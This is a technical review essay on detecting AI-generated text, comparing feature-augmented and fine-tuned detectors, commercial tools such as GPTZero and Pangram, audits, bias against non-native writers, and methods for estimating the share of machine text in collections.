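In May 2026, Mady and colleagues tested this kind of detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*. They computed 62 features for each text, covering perplexity, entropy, burstiness (how unevenly words and punctuation are spread), repetition, vocabulary, coherence between sentences, readability and style. They scored each feature by averaging its correlation and its mutual information with the label in the training texts, and kept the 30 features with the highest scores. Unlike correlation, mutual information also picks up nonlinear relationships.

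A small network gives each of the 30 features a weight that depends on the text:

a = softmax(W₂ ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁ f)))

z = W₃ (a ⊙ f)

p = MLP([h ; z])

Here f is the list of standardised features, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the features are 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5, multiplying entry by entry (the ⊙ above) gives 0.67, −0.49 and 0.05. Another layer converts the 30 weighted features into 128 numbers, z. The detector appends these to the encoder's 768 numbers, h, and a small network (the MLP) classifies the text from all 896.

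The weights depend only on the features, so this part of the detector can't raise a feature's weight in response to an inconclusive output from the encoder. Only the final network can make that adjustment.

Mady and colleagues trained the whole detector on about 148,000 English texts from HC3 Plus, an extension of HC3. They tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on HC3 Plus validation texts, and used it unchanged on every test. This simulates using the detector on a new source without any labelled texts from it. The table gives balanced accuracy, with M4 averaged over its five English domains.

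| Detector | HC3 Plus, questions and answers | HC3 Plus, rewrites | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| BERT with features | 98.8% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.5% | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| DeBERTa with features, average of five runs | 99.7% | 87.3% | 83.2% |

Only the two BERT rows isolate the effect of the features. Adding them produced a tiny gain on HC3 Plus and a gain of 2.3 points on M4. All five M4 domains improved, arXiv by 6.2 points and the others by 0.6 to 2.6. But each BERT figure appears to come from a single run. The five DeBERTa runs on M4 had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If BERT varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the 2.3-point gain suggests that the features help but could be due to chance.

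The features also shifted the balance of errors. The results by domain and generator imply that, over all of M4, adding them raised the share of human texts that BERT classified correctly from 86 to 93 per cent and lowered the share of machine texts it detected from 75 to 73 per cent. A higher threshold for labelling a text as machine-generated might have produced some of the same gain without the features. Mady and colleagues don't report BERT's AUROC on M4, which would help to settle this.

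Mady and colleagues mention evaluating DeBERTa without features but give no score for it, so DeBERTa's 5-point lead over RoBERTa could come from the encoder, the features or both. On a much larger outside collection, the AI-Text-Detection-Pile, plain BERT had an AUROC of 0.876, while the best version of DeBERTa with features had 0.815. The features did improve BERT's balanced accuracy there.

### Translations, summaries and paraphrases

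All four detectors scored about 12 points lower on the harder of the two HC3 Plus tests. In *HC3 Plus*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) built this test from tasks in which the output has to keep the meaning of its source. They had ChatGPT translate sentences, summarise news articles and paraphrase questions, and compared the results with text that people had written for the same purpose. A person and a machine have less freedom to differ when they translate the same sentence than when they answer the same question.

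A RoBERTa detector trained only on HC3's answers was 99.4 per cent accurate on English answers but did badly on translations and summaries. Su and colleagues then trained another on HC3 Plus, which includes all the tasks:

| Training texts | Translation | Summaries | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 57.8% | 58.5% | 83.0% |
| HC3 Plus | 71.4% | 99.2% | 96.5% |

Training almost solved the problem of detecting summaries and paraphrases, so most of the remaining difficulty was in detecting translations. Su and colleagues found that ChatGPT's translations were much closer to the human versions than its summaries or paraphrases were.

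Mady and colleagues' training set probably contained these tasks too, since its 148,000 texts far outnumber the roughly 85,000 English answers in HC3. The drop on rewrites therefore seems to occur more because the texts are similar than because they are unfamiliar. Adding features to BERT raised its score on rewrites by only 0.2 points, as one would expect if the features had little left to measure.

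### What removing features can show

Mady and colleagues ran an ablation on the DeBERTa detector, removing one group of features at a time. Balanced accuracy on M4 fell by 1.7 points without readability features, 1.5 without vocabulary, 1.0 without style and 0.8 without perplexity. They conclude that readability and vocabulary matter most.

These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. Removing a feature group can also understate its value, because another group may provide the same information. For example, long sentences affect both the readability formulas and the style counts.

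Mady and colleagues also tested the model with only one group of features at a time. It scored 83.2 per cent with readability alone, the same as the average of the five runs with all 30 features. It scored 82.9 with coherence, 81.7 with repetition and 80.8 with perplexity. Either a few readability formulas supply nearly all the benefit, or DeBERTa scores about this well whatever the features are. We can't tell which from these ablations because none of them removes every feature.

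With the threshold still fixed, the best DeBERTa detector caught 99.6 per cent of 23,463 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 82.7 per cent of 1,000 answers by the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The hybrid does worse on some newer generators, but neither test included a version without features, so the results don't show whether the features helped.

### DeBERTa with and without the features

In October, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. They trained a larger DeBERTa with and without a branch for 30 features, using 1.55 million texts, mostly from HC3 Plus, M4, MAGE and RAID. This time, a single learned number scaled the whole feature vector, instead of a separate weight scaling each feature.

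The experiment compared four pairs of detectors on RAID's hidden test of 672,000 texts. The pairs differ in whether software first undid disguises, such as lookalike characters, in the training or test texts. The table gives the share of machine-generated texts detected at two false positive rates.

| Texts cleaned | 1% false positives, with features | 1%, without | 5% false positives, with features | 5%, without |
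|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 87.5% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Training only | 75.6% | 79.5% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Neither | 93.6% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Test only | 94.7% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Mady and colleagues conclude that the feature branch never helps, which is true at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the branch was level or slightly ahead in three pairs and almost 7 points ahead in the fourth.

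Much of the loss in detection at the stricter rate comes from poetry. In the first pair, the detector with features caught 38.1 per cent of machine-written poems at 1 per cent false positives, compared with 87.9 per cent without features. At 5 per cent, the figures were 98.5 and 98.6. A few human poems with extremely high machine scores could produce this pattern. If the features gave such scores to three human poems in every hundred, the threshold would have to rise above two of them to flag only one, and many machine poems would then fall below it. With five false positives allowed, those three poems would have little effect on the threshold. This fits Mady and colleagues' suggestion that the features contribute confident errors because poems break the usual patterns of sentence length and punctuation.

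On scientific abstracts, the features helped in all four pairs, by 2 to 11 points at the 1 per cent rate. Features that are misleading in one genre can evidently be useful in another.

Mady and colleagues tested what the feature branch contributed by switching it off in a trained detector and rescoring 20,000 texts. The scores, before conversion to probabilities, moved by 1.75 on average, enough to turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.85. But AUROC stayed at 0.993, and the share of machine texts caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points. On familiar text, then, the features changed the scores considerably but did little to help separate human from machine text. A detector trained without the branch performed just as well, which also counts against a regularising effect.

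The branch had inconsistent effects on other collections. At the 1 per cent rate, it lowered the score by 23.4 points on SemEval-2024 and 7.7 on the HC3 Plus rewrites, but raised it by about 3 on *M4GT-Bench*. Each configuration was run only once, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure. The losses on poetry and SemEval are too large to be explained by this variation. The smaller differences could be noise, even though the overall result at 1 per cent has the same sign in all four pairs.

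### Two systems from SemEval-2024

Features looked more useful in two entries to the SemEval-2024 competition. Petukhova, Kazakov and Kochmar (2024), in *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and then trained a separate small network on its pooled vector combined with various features. The features could not have regularised RoBERTa, because its training had already finished.

They trained the small network on either the full training set or a reduced one that kept all the machine texts but only those human texts that came from WikiHow. The table gives accuracy on the development set, where all the machine texts came from BLOOMz, which generated none of the training texts.

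| Input to the small network | Full training set | Reduced training set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa vector | 74% | 83% |
| With 10 measures of lexical diversity | 73% | 95% |
| With readability and text statistics | 72% | 81% |
| With stylometry | 73% | 82% |
| With all features except stylometry | 76% | 90% |

Adding lexical diversity raised accuracy by 12 points with the reduced training set but made no difference with the full one. The reduced set is 78 per cent machine text, so training on it probably made the network more likely to flag texts as machine-generated. Accuracy alone can't distinguish that effect from better ranking of machine texts above human ones. BLOOMz's vocabulary may also have been unusual. On the test essays, which came from six generators, the version with lexical diversity was 91 per cent accurate, compared with 88 per cent for the organisers' RoBERTa. Petukhova and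 colleagues give no test score for the RoBERTa vector alone, so the choice of training texts could explain the whole 3-point lead.

The hand-designed features did surprisingly well without RoBERTa. A network that used only stylometric features and the grammatical roles of entities from sentence to sentence was 84 per cent accurate on the test essays. That is 15 points above the official score of the feature-based Groningen entry, so hand-designed features could do better in the competition than that entry did.

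In *Team art-nat-HHU at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Ciccarelli, Genz and colleagues (2024) used features to correct a fine-tuned model's mistakes. They further trained OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 on 8,000 machine-written and 2,000 human-written texts. Texts that RoBERTa labelled human then went to one small network for a second classification, and texts it labelled machine-written went to another. Both networks used 26 inputs, including word difficulty, parts of speech and sentiment. On the test set, RoBERTa alone reached 75 per cent accuracy, a network with only the linguistic features reached 58 per cent, and the combined system reached 85 per cent.

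The breakdown of the corrections shows where the 10 points came from:

| Change made by the correcting networks | Right | Wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine label changed to human | 6,189 | 2,500 | 3,689 |
| Human label changed to machine | 86 | 153 | −67 |

RoBERTa had wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the human essays, which Ciccarelli and colleagues attribute to the excess of machine texts in its training. The networks' corrections mostly undid that bias, reversing 73 per cent of the wrong flags but only 14 per cent of the correct ones. However, the networks also took RoBERTa's scores as input, so they could have learned to require a higher score before labelling a text as machine-generated. A fair control would adjust RoBERTa's threshold without using the features, but Ciccarelli and colleagues don't report one.

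### Small gains and null results

Zhang and Xie (2025), in *Multi-Hierarchical Feature Detection for Large Language Model Generated Text*, combined DeBERTa with features from parse trees and GPT-2 probabilities. Their system was 89.7 per cent accurate on one small collection and 90.3 per cent on another, 0.4 and 0.5 points above a fine-tuned BERT. Both gains are smaller than the reported spreads of 1.2 and 0.9 points, so neither can be distinguished from noise. The system tripled memory use and took 485 milliseconds per text instead of 115, partly because parsing alone took longer than running DeBERTa.

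When Zhang and Xie trained on one collection and tested on the other, the combined system averaged 84.2 per cent and BERT 81.6. A simple log-probability score reached 84.4, so neither system had an advantage over it on unfamiliar text.

In Zhang and Xie's ablation, DeBERTa's part of the system scored 84.8 per cent alone and 89.7 per cent with both kinds of feature added. This counts against their inference that modern neural models already capture most of what the features measure. The overall gain looks small only because the comparison is with BERT, which did better than DeBERTa alone. Each collection had fewer than 1,600 question-answer pairs, so DeBERTa, the larger encoder, may have had too few examples to learn from, and the features made up for it.

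In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt the hybrid detector that won the 2023 AuTexTification competition. The detector combined a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a network that took token probabilities as input. The table gives macro-F1 for telling human from machine text in the competition's test genres, which were not in the training data.

| Part of the system | English | Spanish |
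|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder alone | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.887 | 0.764 |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.717 |
| Both, with word frequency and grammar | 0.796 | 0.743 |

Here, adding the fine-tuned encoder to the token probabilities lowered the score in both languages. The encoder was useful for a different task, identifying which model generated a text. On that task in English, the encoder alone scored 0.573, compared with 0.478 for token probabilities.

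Results from the rebuilt system also cast doubt on the 7-point gain that Przybyła and colleagues reported from adding word-frequency and grammar features. Over three runs in English, the average score was 0.788 without these features and 0.793 with them, and the runs with them had a standard deviation of 0.077. The original team's published code did produce a gain, from 0.603 to 0.699, but both scores were far below the reported ones. Skurla and colleagues had to replace some unavailable models and reconstruct missing details, so their experiment isn't an exact repeat of the original.

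They then added 26 stylometric features to a random forest that already used the token-probability network's output. The forest's English score rose from 0.875 to 0.877, well within the variation between runs. Shuffling the network's output across texts lowered the final version's score by 0.299 on average over both tasks and languages, while shuffling the measures of lexical diversity, the most useful of the new features, lowered it by 0.035.

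Across these experiments, the features helped most when the fine-tuned model had too little training data or was badly biased. They added almost nothing to a large DeBERTa trained on 1.55 million texts when it was tested on text similar to its training data. This suggests that the features mostly make up for inadequate training and a poorly chosen threshold. The consistent gain on scientific abstracts is the best evidence that they sometimes add information that a well-trained model misses, but they hurt performance on poetry, so adding them without testing each genre is risky.

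## Detectors in use and estimates for whole collections

GPTZero, one of the best-known commercial detectors, began with likelihood features and later dropped them. Its first version, released in January 2023, measured a text's perplexity and its "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies over the document. The company's reasoning, as Tian explains it in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, was that people vary their phrasing while language models keep choosing words by the same rule, so low burstiness suggests a machine. Tian also gives a rule of thumb that a text with a perplexity above 85 is probably human. But the human answers in HC3 have a median perplexity of only 44 under GPT-2, so a cut-off like this depends heavily on the scoring model and the kind of text.

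According to an update at the top of the same page, GPTZero stopped using both measures in autumn 2023. GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still listed both as in use in September 2025. The July 2026 version limits them to the period before autumn 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that audited detectors in 2026, still describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness.

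In *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network trained on labelled texts. They chose this design because it did better on familiar text than zero-shot and likelihood-based methods. Their database has about 28.5 million documents. The network classifies each text as human, AI or mixed. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in yes-or-no detectors, where a score of 50 per cent could mean that a machine wrote half the document or that the detector is unsure about all of it. A last step changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to human, to limit false accusations. The company keeps the architecture secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the network started from a pretrained model.

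Adam and colleagues also trained XGBoost on about 20 features selected from about 200 per class. It was about 90 per cent accurate. The neural detector scored between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent in five genres, but on different texts, so the gap doesn't fairly measure the difference between the methods.

### How Pangram learns from false positives

Emi and Spero (2024) give more detail about the training of Pangram, a rival detector, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They describe a slightly modified transformer and a pool of about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. They don't say whether the network started from pretrained weights, but it learns its features from labelled text, as a fine-tuned detector does.

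Each human text in the training set has a "synthetic mirror", a machine text on the same subject and of about the same length. If the human text is a three-star review of a restaurant, Emi and Spero prompt a language model to write a three-star review of that restaurant with the same number of words. This stops the detector from using the subject, length or star rating as a shortcut. They also remove titles and stock openings that would identify the text as machine-generated.

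Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 random examples per domain, and did not rise above 98 per cent even with a million examples in total. Emi and Spero argue that most of the texts were too easy. Since the error signal is p − y, a human text (y = 0) with a machine probability p of 0.001 contributes almost nothing, while one with a probability of 0.95 contributes 950 times as much. Nearly all the texts in a random batch are like the first.

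Emi and Spero therefore trained a first detector, ran it over the pool of human texts, and collected up to 10,000 texts per domain that it had wrongly flagged as machine-generated. They generated a mirror for each, added the texts and their mirrors to the training set, and trained again, repeating these steps until the detector stopped improving. With this method, called hard negative mining, they also avoided generating millions of mirrors for texts that the detector already classified well.

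The false positive rate fell from 2.29 to 0.02 per cent on about four million human texts kept out of this process, and from 5.34 to 0.05 per cent on Wikipedia. It also fell on email, which Emi and Spero had left out of training, from 6.60 per cent to either 0.00 or 0.8 per cent, as they report both figures. The company ran these tests itself, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't include the share of machine texts missed, which could have risen.

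A feature-based detector could go through the same cycle but would probably gain less, because retraining can't separate a wrongly flagged essay from its mirror if their feature values are almost the same.

### Independent audits

The first large audits were discouraging. A widely cited 2023 audit by Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested twelve public tools along with Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck and called them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice*. The tools tended to label machine text as human.

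Later audits found much better detection products. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. They tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GPT-2 text. The table gives each detector's errors at a threshold of 0.5.

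| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 texts missed | Claude Opus 4 texts missed | Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram clearly first, but much of their evidence depends on thresholds they tuned for each genre on the test texts themselves. Pangram's tuned threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, values no customer could have known in advance. At the common threshold in the table, GPTZero missed fewer machine texts than Pangram for three of the four generators, but it also flagged 14 human passages, while Pangram flagged none.

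Short texts were harder to classify. Going by the results for each genre, GPTZero missed about 9 per cent of machine texts under 50 words and Pangram about 2 per cent. These figures also come from tuned thresholds, so error rates in real use would probably be higher. Originality.ai would not score some of these passages.

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three products on text from newer generators. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 established authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the machine texts, given either a short prompt or five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

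| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain machine texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Imitation alone got a quarter of the scientific texts past the two best detectors. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on a machine text as a miss, which adds a few percentage points to the miss rates of Pangram and GPTZero. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 machine texts. The human texts came from RAID, which either company could have used in training.

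Results on "humanisers", programs that rewrite machine text to evade detection, contradict one another. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most texts rewritten by StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In GPTZero's own test with nine such services and other paraphrasing methods, GPTZero caught 93.5 per cent and Pangram 49.7. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) rewrote abstracts with a humaniser called Undetectable AI, and each detector missed at least 96 per cent of them. A detector's score on one humaniser is evidently a poor predictor of its score on another.

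The two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero, also disagree more on ordinary published text than their test scores would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares them on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, but one detector or the other must be wrong in most of the 118 cases.

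All these audits compare products, which differ in training data, date of last update and choice of threshold as well as in method. They are good evidence that a trained neural detector can work well on current generators, but not that it works because it is neural, since none of them includes a feature-based detector trained on millions of texts. The RoBERTa model in the first table is also a fine-tuned detector, and it flagged nearly everything because it was trained on GPT-2 output.

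### Essays by non-native writers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL English exam and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the TOEFL essays on average as machine-generated and 5.1 per cent of the American ones, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). The seven detectors unanimously flagged about a fifth of the TOEFL essays.

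The essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use common words, which a language model finds easy to predict. In a run of four words, replacing a word of probability 0.25 with a rarer synonym of probability 0.005 multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing therefore tends to flag people who write with a small vocabulary.

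Liang and colleagues tested this by editing the essays, in a study reprinted in the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the words in the American essays made the detectors flag more of them. Perversely, using ChatGPT could make a student's essay look more human to the detectors.

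Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the reverse pattern in perplexity, with essays by non-native writers harder to predict than those by native pupils. This is probably because misspelt words and wrong endings are improbable, and Czech grammar offers many chances to make such errors. They then trained a word-count classifier and fine-tuned a Czech RoBERTa on the same texts, and tested both alongside Plagramme, a commercial detector. The table gives false positive rates.

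| Human texts | Word counts | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by non-native writers | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Essays by native pupils | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

None of the three was consistently harder on non-native writers. The first version of the fine-tuned model had seemed to be, flagging 47.6 per cent of the non-native essays and 28.4 per cent of the native ones. But the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that prevents a line break. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for native essays jumped to 57.6 per cent. (The table shows a later version, trained with random changes to the spacing.)

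The table also compares the two kinds of detector on unfamiliar text. Both were about 99 per cent accurate on familiar text. On unfamiliar text, the word-count detector did much better than the fine-tuned one on essays but much worse on abstracts, so neither was safe to use on a new genre.

At least one detector still shows the bias in English. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23.1 per cent of Liang's TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must have caused those errors. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09 per cent of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. This may well be because Pangram's training pool includes 165,000 texts by people writing English as a second language.

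The best independent evidence on GPTZero comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), who ran it on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. It flagged almost nothing from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and they found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. With five essays each, even a 0.7 per cent error rate per essay would have meant wrongly flagging about 3.5 per cent of applicants. However, they counted only high-confidence verdicts, and people applying to a competitive programme in English probably write it better than most learners.

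Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using records from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of three trained classifiers were 93.1 per cent for RoBERTa, 88.3 for RADAR and 16.7 for *MAGE*'s detector, while the rate for Binoculars was close to zero. These rates alone don't prove a bias against non-native writers, because the same kind of RoBERTa model flagged 95 per cent of general English text in Jabarian and Imas's audit. Professional editing by native speakers lowered the scores of some detectors and raised those of others, so no one style of English protects a writer from all of them.

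### Estimating the share of machine text

Weak features are much more useful for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written than for classifying a single text. Suppose a certain adjective occurs in 2 per cent of human abstracts and 10 per cent of machine-written ones. It is nearly worthless as a test for a single abstract, because it misses 90 per cent of the machine-written ones and, with equal numbers of both classes, would be right only 54 per cent of the time.

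Now take 10,000 abstracts by unknown writers, of which 360, or 3.6 per cent, contain the word. If a share α of them are machine-written, the expected rate is a mixture of the two known rates:

r = (1 − α)h + αm

where h is the human rate and m the machine rate. Solving for α gives

α = (r − h) / (m − h) = (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.20

so about 20 per cent of the abstracts are machine-written, although we can't tell which ones. Chance makes the observed rate vary, but less and less as the collection grows:

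| Abstracts in the collection | Standard error of the 20% estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 7.4 points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.7 points |

Liang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They estimated word rates, mainly for adjectives, from reviews written before ChatGPT and from reviews that they had a language model write. These rates give each text x a probability P(x) under human writing and Q(x) under machine writing. The estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

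Σ log[ (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) ]

With a single word, this method gives the same answer as the formula above. Each additional word adds some evidence and shrinks the standard error. "Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences.

Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, do not need sample machine texts. They use a word's earlier trend to predict how often it should occur, then measure how far the actual rate exceeds the prediction. If a word occurred in 1.8 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.9 per cent in 2022, the trend predicts 2.1 per cent for 2024. If the actual rate is 5.1 per cent, the excess is 3 percentage points. By the mixture formula, the excess r − h equals α(m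 − h), and since m − h cannot be more than 1, α must be at least 0.03. The true share is probably much higher, because many machine-written abstracts don't contain the word. Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a longer list raises this lower limit. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

Words can also become more common because people write about new subjects, as "covid" did in 2020. But most of the excess words in 2024 were stylistic verbs and adjectives, and a new disease or method would not explain their rise.

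A commercial detector can also be used to estimate the share of AI texts in a collection. The formula still works if r is the share of texts flagged, h the false positive rate and m the recall. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, the standard error for 10,000 texts would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. Simple word counts are therefore less precise than a good detector, but they are accurate enough, and anyone can check them. The estimate also depends on which detector is used. In the newspaper sample, Pangram would give a higher share of AI articles than GPTZero. Isley and colleagues estimated that 56 per cent of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, and consider this an underestimate because detectors are set to avoid false positives.

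A larger collection reduces chance error, which makes the estimate more precise, but it does not correct for a wrong value of h or m. If people have picked up the adjective from reading machine text, so that the human rate is now 2.8 per cent, the true share is (3.6 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.8), or 11 per cent, and the estimate of 20 per cent is nearly double that. If a newer generator uses the word in only 6 per cent of its abstracts while the human rate stays at 2 per cent, the true share is 40 per cent, twice the estimate.

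Both changes are likely. Writers who hear that a word suggests they used a machine can delete it, and companies can train their models to avoid it. Researchers can measure m again for each new generator, but h is harder to update because they can no longer be sure that a recent text was written by a human. The excess-vocabulary method has the same weakness, since it relies on a trend from before ChatGPT that gets older every year. Commercial detectors have it too, because their false positive rates are also measured mostly on old human texts.

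### Cost, speed and explanations

Counting words costs almost nothing and can be done on an ordinary computer. Jabarian and Imas calculated that Pangram charges an average of 2.3 cents per passage, Originality.ai 4.2 cents and GPTZero 5.7 cents. Screening a million passages would therefore cost between about $23,000 and $57,000. These fees matter more for a website that checks every review than for a teacher with thirty essays.

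Neural detectors are fast enough for most uses. Adam and colleagues measured a median response time of 480 milliseconds for GPTZero with ten users at once on a server with a graphics processor. Detectors that use hand-designed features are not always faster. Zhang and Xie's parsing step, for example, was slow. A school can run either a simple classifier or an open fine-tuned model on its own machines, without sending students' work to an outside company.

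Feature-based detectors are easier to explain. With logistic regression, a teacher could tell a student exactly how much the average sentence length added to the score, and SHAP gives a similar breakdown for tree-based classifiers. GPTZero's nearest equivalent, Deep Scan, scores each sentence by how much its presence changes the probability of AI authorship. In a test on 100 documents, removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered that probability. But the student learns only which sentences raised the probability, not why they raised it.

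Simple features can't fill this gap for a neural detector. Karr and colleagues found that scores from Pangram and GPTZero rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, but the rank correlations were only 0.30 to 0.35, so each feature accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how the detectors rank texts.

Even a clear explanation of a detector's verdict may not help someone who has been wrongly accused, because explaining the evidence doesn't make it stronger. An honest writer may also use long sentences and rarely hedge, and can't disprove the conclusion from the text.

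An accurate verdict can also lead to an unfair accusation. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash lightly edit 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited versions and GPTZero 38 per cent. A model had changed these texts, but many institutions allow that kind of help. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools never treat a score as sufficient evidence and that they also look at the drafting history. Emi and Spero likewise discourage using Pangram alone to judge academic honesty.

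Even a small error rate can affect many people. CUNY Graduate Center cites a calculation that, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, detectors would wrongly flag 223,500 of the 22.35 million essays that first-year college students write. The Authors Guild warns that an author can lose a contract and their reputation over a false positive. It describes a prize story in the magazine *Granta* that Pangram labelled AI-generated. The magazine and the prize's organisers stood by the story. Some authors now change their style to avoid sounding like a machine.
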